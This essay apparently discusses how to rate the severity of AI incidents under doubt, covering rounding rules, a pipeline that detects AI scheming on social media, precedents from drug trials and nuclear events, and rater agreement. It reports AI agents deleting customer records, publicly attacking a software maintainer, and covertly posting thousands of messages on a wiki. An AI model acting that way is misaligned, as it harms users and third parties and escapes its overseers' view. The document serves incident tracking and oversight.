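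Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm lower than the potential harm because Moltbook fixed the problem before any known misuse, but an attacker could have caused severe financial loss, privacy violations and damage to infrastructure. They also tested a version in which attackers used the tokens for financial transactions, and the actual harm rating rose to 4 or 5. The lower rating in the real case assumes that nobody malicious got in before the researchers did, which only Moltbook's access logs could confirm.

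A written rule on whether the scale covers potential harm can prevent an argument between a rater who chooses 3 and one who chooses 4. If the scale covers only harm done, the case is a 2 or a 3. If it also covers potential harm, the rating for that should go in a separate field. The remaining doubt, between 2 and 3 for harm done or between 4 and 5 for potential harm, is much smaller.

One objection to rating potential harm is that almost any incident could have been a catastrophe under different circumstances. The AI Incident Database limits this problem by requiring that an event has occurred. It classes a risk that hasn't yet led to harm or near harm as an "issue", a category McGregor and colleagues created after a backlog of such submissions had built up over two years.

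Criterion 8 is narrower because it requires the harm to have been "closely averted". Gomez and colleagues don't always apply this limit. They sent one alert about an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The harm was level 2 or 3, and nothing worse had nearly happened, but they sent the alert because similar behaviour could reach level 4 or 5 if many agents did it. That may be a good reason to investigate, but it is a future risk, not a near miss. A stricter rule would let the rater imagine only one fact about the event being different, such as whether a backup worked.

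Near misses are also hard to define. Harm may have been avoided because a safeguard worked as intended or only by luck, and sometimes minor harm occurs while something much worse is narrowly avoided. Gomez and colleagues leave these cases unresolved, and they report that the OECD included near misses among hazards because experts couldn't reliably tell them apart from other events without harm. Rating actual and potential severity in separate fields makes the distinction less important. A case with minor harm and a narrow escape can be rated low in the first field and high in the second, without anyone having to decide which kind of event it was.

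Finally, counting potential harm could inflate the statistics. That is a good reason to keep the two ratings separate, but not to ignore near misses. Similarly, under international banking rules, banks use near misses to study what could go wrong, but don't add them directly to the losses they use to calculate how much capital they need.

### A checklist for the coding-agent case

A rater can settle most of the coding-agent case, in which a backup restored most of the deleted customer records, in this order:

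1. Decide which events belong to the incident. The deletion, the interruption, the recovery and any later lawsuit form one incident. If the same agent deletes another company's records, create a linked record for it.
2. Set the dates. The incident began when the agent deleted the records. Record separately when the service returned and when the database listed the incident.
3. Check the role of AI. The company and the developer disagree about who was at fault, but both accept that the agent carried out the deletion. Include the case, and don't lower its grade because of the dispute.
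4. Grade the harm done. Count the records that nobody could restore, the interruption and the financial loss. Leave out the records that the backup saved.
5. If the scale covers potential harm, grade it in a separate field and change only one fact. Without a working backup, the company would have lost all its customer records. Don't imagine the same agent at a hospital.
6. Check whether more than one level still fits. Suppose credible estimates of the loss range from $400,000 to $2 million. On the expert survey's anchors, the financial harm could be level 2 or level 3, and the rater needs either a better estimate or a tie-break rule.

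## When to round up and when to round down

In the coding-agent case, suppose the rater sees a 30% chance that the company lost more than $1 million, the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is more likely to be right, but level 3 may still be the better choice, because rating the incident too low could do far more damage than rating it too high.

### The cost of each mistake

A short calculation shows when rounding up is worthwhile. It needs three quantities:

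- p is the chance that the higher level is right.
- O is the cost of rating the incident too high.
- U is the cost of rating it too low.

A rater who rounds up is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × O. A rater who rounds down is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × U. Rounding up is cheaper when (1 − p) × O is less than p × U, which rearranges to:

p > O / (O + U)

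Suppose a needless investigation of the coding agent would waste $2,000 of staff time (O), while a missed weakness would cost $18,000 on average (U). The cutoff is O / (O + U), which is 2,000 / 20,000, or 0.1. If p is 0.3, the expected cost is $1,400 for rounding up and $5,400 for rounding down. The team should round up, even though the lower level is more than twice as likely to be right.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

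| Cost of rating too low | Cutoff | Case with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the cost of rating too high | 0.75 | Round down |
| The same | 0.5 | Round down |
| 3 times | 0.25 | Round up |
| 9 times | 0.1 | Round up |
| 99 times | 0.01 | Round up |

Rough estimates of U and O are often enough. A case with p = 0.3 rounds up whenever U is more than about 2.3 times O, so a team doesn't need to decide whether a missed warning is five or fifty times as bad as a false alarm.

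The calculation also shows a weakness in rules such as "if in doubt, take the higher level", which give no cutoff for how likely the higher level must be. One rater may round up when that chance is 5%, and another only when it is 40%. "Take the higher level if it has at least a one-in-ten chance of being right" is longer but leaves less to each rater's habits.

When three or more levels are possible, the rater can apply the rule one boundary at a time. Suppose an incident has a 60% chance of being level 2, a 25% chance of being level 3 and a 15% chance of being level 4, and the cutoff is 10% at both boundaries. The chance that it belongs above level 2 is 40%, so the rater moves up. The chance that it belongs above level 3 is 15%, so the rater moves up again and chooses level 4, the least likely of the three. If that looks excessive, the consequences of rating too high or too low are probably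 different at the upper boundary, and each boundary can have its own cutoff. Separate cutoffs suit ordinal scales because the steps between levels aren't equal.

The rule works best when the doubt concerns a fact. A rater can be 30% sure that a loss was above $1 million, because an auditor could check. If everyone knows the size of the loss and disagrees only about whether it was "serious", there is no unknown fact to assign a probability to. The rater could estimate the chance that the people who run the scale would call the loss serious, but it would be simpler for those people to define the word.

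### Why the rule fails for counting

Suppose a tracker has ten incidents like this one, each with a 30% chance of belonging at the higher level. About three of them are truly severe. If the tracker rounds them all up, it counts ten severe incidents, about seven too many, and if it rounds them all down, it counts none. Changing the cutoff doesn't help, because all ten incidents have the same probability and so fall on the same side of any cutoff.

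A response team handles each incident separately, and a false alarm about one doesn't make up for a missed warning about another. In a total, however, opposite errors cancel out. An accurate count needs roughly equal numbers of errors in each direction, but a rounding rule pushes them all the same way.

If ten cases each have a probability of 0.3, adding up the probabilities gives three, which is the right answer on average. The true number could still easily be two or five. If the cases are independent, there is about a 92% chance that it is between one and five, and about a 3% chance that it is zero.

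### A pipeline with opposite instructions

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, uses both kinds of rounding in a single pipeline. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for evidence of "scheming", which means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share. The search also covers "scheming-related" behaviour that has only one of the two elements, such as an agent that openly ignores an instruction. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe four stages:

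1. Collection. The software looks for posts that mention AI together with either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm. A post must also include an image or a link to a shared chat, since the Centre wants transcripts rather than opinions.
2. Screening. A fast, cheap language model rates the signs of scheming in each post as none, low, medium or high.
3. Scoring. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the post and any screenshots and scores the post from 0 to 9.
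4. Analysis. Posts that score at least 5 go forward. The Centre removes those that describe experiments and merges those that describe the same event, and what remains are its incidents.

The screening prompt includes the instruction "When in doubt, rate it higher." The aim is to miss as few relevant posts as possible, even if many irrelevant ones pass. Only posts rated "high" seem to pass, since the paper describes the posts that passed in the same words that define that rating. About 183,000 of 3.4 million posts passed, and only 895 of those, roughly one in 200, later scored 5 or more.

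The scoring prompt has the opposite instruction: "When uncertain between two scores, choose the lower one." If it is unclear whether a post shows scheming or an ordinary error, the model must treat it as an ordinary error. Before giving a score of 7 or more, the model has to consider whether a sceptical AI safety researcher who saw only the post would find the incident genuine and noteworthy.

Both instructions make sense under the cost rule. A post that wrongly passes the screen leads to one more request to a language model, but a post that wrongly fails is not reviewed again. U is therefore many times O, and the cutoff should be very low. At the scoring stage, a post that wrongly reaches 5 is counted in a published total and can mislead policymakers and reporters, so O is much higher than at the screening stage.

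Shaffer Shane and colleagues have another reason for the second instruction. They found that early versions of the scoring prompt produced inflated scores, so they added guidance to make the model more conservative. Rounding down here corrects the model's bias toward high scores, which is separate from the question of which mistake is worse.

A tie-break rule is a rather imprecise way to correct bias. It applies only when the model is unsure, so it doesn't help when the model confidently gives a 7 to a post that deserves a 5. If the Centre switches to a model that doesn't inflate scores, the same instruction could also make scores too low. The Centre compared nine models' scores with those of human reviewers before it chose Opus 4.6, but the paper doesn't appear to compare scores with and without the instruction, so the size of the instruction's effect is unknown.

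### What the Centre's score measures

The 0-to-9 rubric grades the "strength and credibility" of the evidence that scheming or something like it took place. Its levels are summarized below.

| Score | What the post contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant |
| 1 | Unexpected behaviour that is clearly an ordinary error or the user's own doing |
| 2 | A claim of scheming with no evidence |
| 3 | Some evidence, but another explanation is at least as plausible |
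| 4 | Evidence of unusual behaviour, but incomplete, unclear or open to other plausible explanations |
| 5 | Clear evidence that points to scheming more than to error, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable concealment |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
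| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour |

Levels up to 4 depend mainly on evidence. Levels from 5 upwards also depend on seriousness, so a single score mixes the two. For example, a post with a complete chat log in which an agent deletes a temporary folder against instructions could score 5. So could a post with a cropped screenshot in which an agent seems to delete a customer database and hide the deletion, though an investigator would want to read that post first.

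When the evidence is in doubt, rounding down records that it is weak, as the rubric is designed to do. But if the doubt is about how serious the behaviour was, rounding down makes a well-documented incident look milder. Nobody can tell from the score alone which kind of doubt lowered it, although the model does have to write a few sentences explaining its choice.

The Centre warns that the scores are a relative signal for deciding what to look into, not an absolute measure of severity. For example, only one incident in the dataset got the top score, an 8: an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm from the same incident at 2 or 3 out of 5. The gravest harm in the Centre's data, a murder-suicide allegedly linked to a chatbot, scored lower than the attack on the maintainer, presumably because it is unclear whether the chatbot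 was pursuing a goal.

The pipeline scores harm separately, and a fault in that part of the prompt forces some rounding. The prompt defines seven levels of harm, from none to catastrophic, but the output format accepts only five, from none to very high. A model must therefore record "very low" harm as either "none" or "low", and "catastrophic" harm as "very high".

The prompt also contradicts itself on missing evidence. Under the rubric, a claim with no transcript scores 2, but under a separate instruction, any post without one scores 0. This rarely matters, because neither score reaches 5. But one of the paper's examples, a post about an agent that published malicious software packages, scored at least 5 despite having no transcript, so the model evidently doesn't always follow the rules in its prompt.

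Rounding matters most between 4 and 5, because only posts that score at least 5 count as incidents. A post that could be a 4 or a 5 is scored 4 and left out of the total, whereas one that could be a 6 or a 7 counts either way. Most incidents are also close to this boundary, since 516 of the Centre's 698 scored exactly 5.

### Drug trials round up

Medicine has used a written tie-break rule for much longer. The AIDS division of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) oversees more than 300 trials, whose staff grade adverse events from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). An adverse event is any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that follows a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. If an event could be either of two grades, NIAID's *Table for Grading the Severity of Adult and Pediatric Adverse Events* (2017) requires staff to "select the higher of the two".

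The same rule applies when a value falls between two numerical anchors. In an example from NIAID's 2004 version of the table, grade 1 is 2.5 times the upper limit of normal and grade 2 is 2.6 times. A result of 2.53 times the limit falls between them and becomes a grade 2. On the expert survey's scale, a loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5, so the same rule would make it a 5.

NIAID limits the rule in two ways. Staff round up between grades, but they don't grade an abnormal laboratory result that is below grade 1. An event also counts as "life-threatening" only if it put the patient at immediate risk of death as it actually happened. Staff therefore round up when they are unsure what happened, but not because a more severe form of the reaction would have been fatal.

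The table also has a fallback for events it doesn't list, which staff grade by how much the symptoms interfere with daily life and what treatment they need. Symptoms that leave someone unable to carry on their usual activities are grade 3, and symptoms that leave them unable to wash, dress or feed themselves can be grade 4. Scales for AI incidents could use the same approach for psychological harm, where Gomez and colleagues found that anchors based on deaths and money didn't work.

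The drug-trial instructions give no reason for rounding up, though they stress that inconsistent grading can distort analyses and endanger patients. One likely reason is that many trials compare two groups. If staff grade the treated patients and the control group by the same rule, rounding up inflates both totals but distorts the difference between them much less. AI incident trackers have no control group and publish the total itself, so the same rule would inflate their published figures, with no comparison to reduce the effect.

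### Medical devices and nuclear events

EU law on medical devices applies a similar rule to deciding whether to report an incident. Under Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a manufacturer that is uncertain whether an incident is reportable "shall nevertheless submit a report", within the usual deadline. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so a needless report takes little work.

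Manufacturers report trends separately from single incidents. *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) explains that Article 88 requires them to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of incidents. Precautionary reports on single cases therefore don't also have to serve as a measure of whether incidents are becoming more frequent or severe.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes each as about ten times more severe than the one below. Raters assess an event's effects on people and the environment, on radiological barriers, and on the plant's layers of safety measures. They then assign the highest of the three levels, much as the expert survey used the most severe type of harm.

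When details are missing early on, the IAEA allows a provisional rating, followed by a final rating and an explanation of any difference. Japan, for example, first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 5 and later raised it to level 7, a roughly hundredfold difference on this scale. Japan raised the rating after treating the events at three reactors as one and adding together the radioactive material they had released, so the way it grouped the events affected the rating as much as any new measurement did.

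A final INES rating can wait because the scale exists mainly to inform the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't require power plants to use it when they classify events or notify outside authorities. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* also advises against using it to compare the safety of plants, operators or countries.

| Rule | What the rater is unsure about | Direction | Use of the result |
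|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's screening prompt | Whether a post is relevant | Up | Decides whether a stronger model reads it |
| Centre's scoring prompt | Which score fits | Down | Decides whether it counts as an incident |
| NIAID table | Which of two grades fits | Up | Safety data from clinical trials |
| EU medical device regulation | Whether an incident is reportable | Report it | Alerts the authority |
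| INES | Facts that are not yet known | Provisional rating, revised later | Informs the public |

These rules differ on which way to round, but each suits its use fairly well. The screening prompt and the device regulation, which call for precaution most clearly, both apply before someone else checks the case.

### The case for rounding up

The main argument for rounding up is that incidents with low grades tend not to be investigated, so nobody discovers if the grade was too low. If the grade was too high, the people who investigate the incident will find out.

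OpenAI's "wiki incident" is the kind of warning that people could overlook if it were given a low severity rating. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had written the posts, using the wiki as a message board. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the same behaviour seen in the Hugging Face breach.

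On most harm scales, unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned wiki are negligible. But Moody (2026) quotes an account that dates some of the edits to 26 May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Someone who had investigated the posts as a possible sign of something worse might have learned about the behaviour in time.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had that chance. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported only that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. The example also relies on hindsight, because people tend to forget the odd episodes that led nowhere.

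A stronger argument is that a company rating its own incidents may count only its own costs. In the worked example, a missed weakness costs $18,000 and a false alarm costs $2,000. Suppose that customers would bear $12,000 of the $18,000. If the company ignores that share, its U is $6,000 and its cutoff rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If a high grade would also bring $4,000 worth of bad publicity, its O rises to $6,000 and its cutoff to 0.5. The company would then round down an incident with p = 0.3, which is worse for everyone else, without having misstated any fact or misjudged any probability.

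A written duty to round up means the company can't choose which way to round. It is especially useful when definitions are vague, because whoever applies them could otherwise interpret them in their own favour. After the Hugging Face breach, an expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models involved met the "critical" level in OpenAI's risk policy. The policy's wording leaves room for others to dispute this, and OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about it. That level rates capabilities rather than incidents, but a vaguely worded incident scale would leave a company the same room to dispute a high rating.

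A tie-break rule has no effect on incidents that never reach a rater. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary, and Forlini points out that the company remains free to conceal cases. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the law would be a more durable solution.

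### The case for rounding down

The best-known objection to rounding up is alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop responding to real ones. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour (cited in Parekh, 2026).

Suppose a team has 1,000 ambiguous episodes, of which 100 are truly severe, and time to investigate 200. If it rounds every episode up to the top grade, the grade no longer helps it choose which ones to investigate. Picking 200 at random would find about 20 of the severe cases. If the team instead starts with the episodes most likely to be severe, it will find more, perhaps many more, depending on how good its estimates are.

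The cost rule treats O as fixed, which is reasonable while the team has time to spare. Once the team is fully occupied, every false alarm takes the place of a case that might have been real, so O rises and the cutoff rises with it. The higher cutoff matters even for catastrophic risks, because a team that rounded up almost everything, as the formula seems to require when U is enormous, would lose its ability to find the catastrophe.

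False alarms can also harm people outside the team. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews what agents do and can stop a conversation when it identifies a potential problem. It sometimes flags legitimate activity, which may stop a user's work unnecessarily. OpenAI's documentation limits another harm, false accusation, by defining a flag as a sign that someone should review the agent's actions, not as proof that the agent disobeyed. A monitor can round up more freely when its flags are defined this way.

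Rounding up is riskier in published ratings, because readers take them as findings. Moody complains that talk of agents going "rogue" makes for good headlines but obscures the important issues. The Centre's figures could produce similar headlines. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, and under the published rubric a case can qualify even if the behaviour was minor. If the Centre also rounded up, critics could fairly pick out trivial cases and use them to dismiss the serious ones.

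High grades also divert effort from other incidents. If an authority has ten investigators and sends four to an incident with a small chance of being severe, only six are left for the rest. If one type of incident is consistently harder to document, rounding up will draw attention to it merely because facts are missing.

Rounding up can discourage disclosure. The US vulnerability database's worst-case scores can push vendors to supply missing details, but only because the flaw is already in the catalogue. A company with an AI incident can often say nothing. If a tracker gives every incomplete disclosure the worst plausible grade, a company that publishes one looks more dangerous than a competitor that stays silent. Rounding up for missing facts therefore works better where the law requires companies to report than where reporting is voluntary.

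### A rule for each use

The objections to rounding up are strongest for published grades and weakest for the first look at a case. Most organisations can therefore use more than one rule, provided they write each one down and don't use a grade given for one purpose for another. The rules for the coding-agent case, which has a 30% chance of a loss above $1 million, might be as follows.

A rating used for investigation should be the highest level that has at least a one-in-ten chance of being right. Under this rule, the case gets a 3. If the team has more cases at that level than it can handle, it should start with those most likely to be severe, while also weighing how bad each would be. The rating should be provisional, as on INES, because a rating that is too high does less harm if someone corrects it within a week than if it stays for years.

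A company should report an incident to an authority if there is real doubt about whether it reaches the reporting threshold. For example, if the law required reports of losses above $1 million, a company whose estimates fell on both sides of that figure would report the incident and give the range. This rule is sensible only while a first report is short.

For a public record, the best choice is the level most likely to be right, which here is level 2. This avoids deliberate bias in either direction and doesn't penalize a company for admitting that it lacks a figure. But if ten such cases were all rated level 2, the record would show no severe incidents when about three had occurred, so it also needs to show how likely level 3 was in each case.

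## Recording the doubt

If a public record shows only a 2 for the coding-agent case, readers can't tell that the rater saw a 30% chance of a 3. Raters can record that doubt in at least five ways, which they can combine.

| Method | Entry for the coding-agent case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Range: the lowest and highest defensible levels | 2 to 3 | Which level is more likely |
| Probability for each level | Level 2, 70%; level 3, 30% | Why the rater is unsure |
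| Confidence label | 2, low confidence | Whether the true level could be higher or lower |
| "Insufficient information" | No level | What the rater does know, such as that nobody was hurt |
| Provisional rating with a review date | 2, review on day 60 | How far the rating might move |

Raters who record a range of severity levels need a rule for deciding which levels are defensible. One option is to include every level with at least a one-in-ten chance of being right. A range also works when the doubt is about the wording of the scale rather than a fact.

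Probabilities are useful because people can check them later. If a rater gives level 3 a 30% chance in 50 cases, about 15 of them should turn out to be level 3. If 30 do, the rater has been underestimating severity. Few raters can distinguish a 30% chance from a 35% one, so steps of 10 or 20 percentage points are precise enough.

### "Known" and "potential"

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies what an AI system was for, how it worked and why it failed. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor have annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain it applies, or "potential" if they are less certain but still think it likely. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the corresponding terms are "almost certainly" and "probably". Annotators attach the passages that support each label and can add their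 reasons. Paeth and colleagues point out that later reviewers can upgrade or downgrade a label.

In the first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% were "potential". The doubt varies widely by subject. The database labels the system's goal as "potential" in only three incidents, but it labels convolutional neural networks, a technology common in image recognition, as "known" in 47 incidents and "potential" in 39.

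GMF doesn't cover severity, and its two labels would need changes before they could be used for it. "Potential" means that something is probably true, so a severity level with a 30% chance of being correct would get no label. The coding-agent case would be labeled a "potential" 2, with no record that it might be a 3. A third label, such as "possible", would fix this.

### One confidence rating for a whole incident

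Giudici and colleagues report that the MIT AI Incident Tracker's June 2026 export has one confidence rating per incident and notes on missing information. An earlier update to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations, to help people find the analyses that need another look.

The export gives each incident 30 severity ratings but only one confidence rating. In the coding-agent case, the evidence that nobody was hurt is strong and the evidence about financial harm is weak, so "medium confidence" would describe neither. A separate confidence rating for each kind of harm would be more useful.

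The rating also covers only the quality of the information, but the severity scale itself can create doubt. Even an audited loss of exactly $1 million would fit two levels on the expert survey's anchors.

### Provisional ratings for nuclear events

Provisional ratings on INES, the nuclear event scale, are meant to be quick. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) encourages countries to share significant events internationally within 24 hours if possible, relying on the judgement of people who understand the event. Each country also explains the basis of its rating on a form that officials in other countries can read but the public can't.

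If a large release of radioactive material is possible but hasn't happened, the provisional level will usually reflect only what has happened so far. This avoids speculation, but a provisional 5 doesn't show that the event could become a 7. Recording the highest level that is still plausible alongside the provisional one would solve the problem.

A provisional rating can also stay provisional for a long time. Both of Japan's ratings for the 2011 Fukushima accident, the 5 on 18 March and the 7 on 12 April, were provisional. Japan's industry ministry, METI, said in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that an expert committee would set the official level once the causes were clear and measures to prevent a recurrence had been confirmed. The statement gives no date. An AI incident database could set a review date for every provisional rating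 and flag overdue reviews.

A provisional public rating shouldn't delay the response to an incident. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) advises against using INES ratings to decide on emergency action, because they describe events in retrospect.

### When raters disagree

Some disagreements don't need resolving. METI's statement has two estimates of the radioactive material released at Fukushima, expressed as equivalent amounts of iodine-131. Japan's nuclear regulator estimated 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) from an analysis of the reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation measurements and got 630,000. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels, so both estimates led to the same rating.

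For disagreements that do affect the level, a database could use the following procedure:

1. Two people rate the incident independently from the same evidence. Each records a level, a range and a short written reason, and cites the passages that support it.
2. They compare their ratings and identify the source of any disagreement, such as a disputed fact, the grouping of events or the meaning of a word in the scale.
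3. They discuss the case and try to agree on a level, known as a consensus label. Either can change their mind, but both original ratings stay in the record.
4. If they still disagree about the evidence, a third person rates the incident without seeing the other ratings. The database publishes the middle of the three levels, with a range that covers all of them.
5. If they disagree about what the scale means, the people who run it decide and write the answer into the instructions. A third rater's vote would settle only the case at hand.

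The MIT AI Risk Initiative followed the first part of this procedure in a pilot study of ten incidents. Two reviewers rated each incident independently, using only the reports in the AI Incident Database, and then agreed on consensus labels.

Raters should see each other's work only after they have committed to a severity level. Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new annotators others' labels to encourage them to consider different views. That may help when people are looking for possible causes, but when they are rating severity, the second rater would be tempted to follow the first, and their agreement would mean little.

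Discussion can hide doubt too. If one rater is senior or argues better, ratings of 2 and 4 can become a consensus 4 that looks as certain as one where both raters chose 4 from the start.

### Why the original rating should stay

Early ratings can rise or fall as facts arrive. PocketOS's loss looked permanent until the cloud provider restored the data. Fukushima's rating rose because of new data on the radiation released, not a change in conditions at the plant, according to Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011).

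A rating can also change when nobody has learned anything new about the incident. In June 2025, the MIT tracker replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale and reclassified every incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify them all again with a different model and revised instructions. A revision log should therefore record the reason for each change, along with the old and new levels and the date. Possible reasons include new facts, a different grouping of events, a new scale or rule, a new rater or model, and the correction of a mistake.

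Sometimes a rating changes for several reasons at once. At Fukushima, Japan had a new estimate of the release and also began rating the three reactors together. The IAEA's (2011) briefing on the new rating of 7 also listed the earlier ratings, a separate 5 for each reactor. A reader who saw only the 7 could not tell that the reactors had previously been rated separately.

If editors overwrite old ratings, they lose the evidence of their own systematic errors. Suppose a tracker revises 25 of its first 100 ratings, 20 upwards and five downwards. Its early ratings were evidently too low on the whole, and its raters could correct for that in future, but only if the tracker has kept the original ratings as well as the final ones.

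The error would also distort comparisons between years. Most of last year's incidents would have their revised, higher ratings, while this month's would still have their first ones, so recent incidents would look milder even if nothing had changed. With a log, analysts can compare the first ratings from both years.

Raters are more likely to revisit incidents that journalists have followed up, so a log of revisions is biased toward those incidents. To check the rest, a database could review a random sample of old ratings, whether or not new reports have appeared. According to the AI Incident Database, CSET randomly selected annotations for quality control, though it did so as part of the original annotation process.

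### The coding-agent record at day 2 and day 60

The record below is an invented example. It covers financial harm and uses the expert survey's anchors, which put the boundary between levels 2 and 3 at $1 million. Other kinds of harm would have their own entries.

| Field | Day 2 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Provisional; review due on day 60 | Final, unless new evidence appears |
| Events included | Deletion, interruption and recovery at one company | Same, plus refunds to customers |
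| Evidence | Company statement and two news reports | Audited accounts, the agent's activity log and a report on the recovery |
| Role of AI | Known: the agent deleted the records. Disputed: why it did so | Known: the agent deleted the records after misreading an unclear instruction |
| Records lost for good | Unknown; the company says it restored "most" | 1,000 of 50,000 |
| Interruption | At least 20 hours | 26 hours |
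| Financial loss | Undisclosed; outside estimates run from $400,000 to $2 million | $1.2 million: $400,000 for recovery and $800,000 in refunds |
| Independent ratings | Rater A: 2. Rater B: 3 | Rater A: 3. Rater B: 3 |
| Published level | 2, after discussion | 3 |
| Range | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Probabilities | Level 2, 70%; level 3, 30% | Level 3, 95%; level 2, 5%, as some refunds are in dispute |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low | High |
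| Potential harm, if the backup had failed | 3 | 3 |
| Rule for choosing the level | Most likely level | Most likely level |
| Reason for the change | None yet | New facts; same scale and same rule |

The record keeps both the day 2 entry and the day 60 entry, and readers can see both. The raters first gave level 3 a 30% chance, and such cases should move up about three times in ten, so the move from 2 to 3 doesn't mean that the first rating was careless. Only a pattern across many cases would show that their estimates were wrong.

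The entry on the role of AI changed for a different reason from the severity level. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) traces incidents to the design of the system, to outside conditions and inputs, and to the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. It also links each possible cause to the information needed to test it. In the coding-agent case, the activity log helped explain why the agent deleted the records, and the accounts established how much the deletion cost.

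### The costs of recording doubt

The most obvious drawback of recording doubt is the time it takes. Pittaras and McGregor found that GMF annotation took 20 to 30 minutes per incident when annotators also had to create new labels, and three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. These figures are only a rough guide to severity ratings. But an extra five minutes for each of the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents would add about 133 hours of work per rater, and an extra 30 minutes would add 800.

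A database could keep the full record only for cases where more than one severity level fits. For the rest, a level and a one-sentence reason would be enough, provided that the random checks include some of them.

Many readers want a single number, and a journalist with room for one sentence will probably leave out the probabilities. Researchers can ignore recorded doubt too. Giudici and colleagues describe the tracker's confidence ratings and notes on missing information as useful for interpreting the data, but don't use them in their severity calculations. People are more likely to keep a compact form such as "2 (range 2–3)". In a downloadable dataset, the lowest and highest levels should have their own columns next to the published level, so that analysts can calculate limits for a trend.

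Early ratings can also be unfair to the company involved. At a 2002 meeting with the US nuclear regulator, the industry's trade association warned that provisional INES ratings could harm a utility without good reason. It asked that utilities be allowed to review and comment on each report before the regulator submitted it (NRC, *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale*, 2002).

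A company often knows facts that the rater has missed, so inviting corrections makes sense. But a company that can delay publication has a reason to do so, and the IAEA warns that slow communication leaves room for speculation. An incident database could publish on schedule, log the company's comments and let the raters decide whether to change the severity level.

Finally, raters can use "unknown" to avoid a difficult decision. In CSETv0, 44 of the 100 incidents are unclear on whether harm occurred, and the AI Incident Database lists 24 as unclear on whether the incident was intentional. Many of these answers may be justified, since news reports often omit such details. But the label alone doesn't show whether the annotator lacked a crucial fact or just found the case hard.

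Raters are less likely to choose "unknown" if they have to give a reason. They should have to name the missing fact and explain why even a wide range of levels wouldn't work. In the coding-agent case, the rater doesn't know the size of the loss on day 2 but has good grounds to exclude levels 4 and 5. Rating the incident "unknown" would discard that knowledge and leave it out of any count of severity levels.

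## How far human raters agree

On day 2 of the coding-agent case, one rater chose level 2 and the other chose level 3. If raters differ this way in a large share of cases, a tracker's counts depend partly on who did the rating. A database can measure how often raters differ by having two people rate the same sample of incidents independently and comparing their ratings before they discuss them.

### Why 90% agreement can be weak

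The simplest measure is exact match, the share of cases in which both raters choose the same level. Suppose raters A and B sort 100 incidents as follows.

| | B: severe | B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: severe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not severe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters match in 90 of 100 cases, so their agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked a random 10% of incidents as severe, without reading the reports, would both choose "severe" in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and "not severe" in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%.

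Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, this is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

The kappa of 0.44 reflects a real weakness, because the raters agreed on only five of the 15 incidents that at least one of them called severe. If severe incidents had been as common as the others, with 45 agreed severe, 45 agreed not severe and the same ten disagreements, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Someone who marked every incident "not severe" without reading it would also match B 90% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

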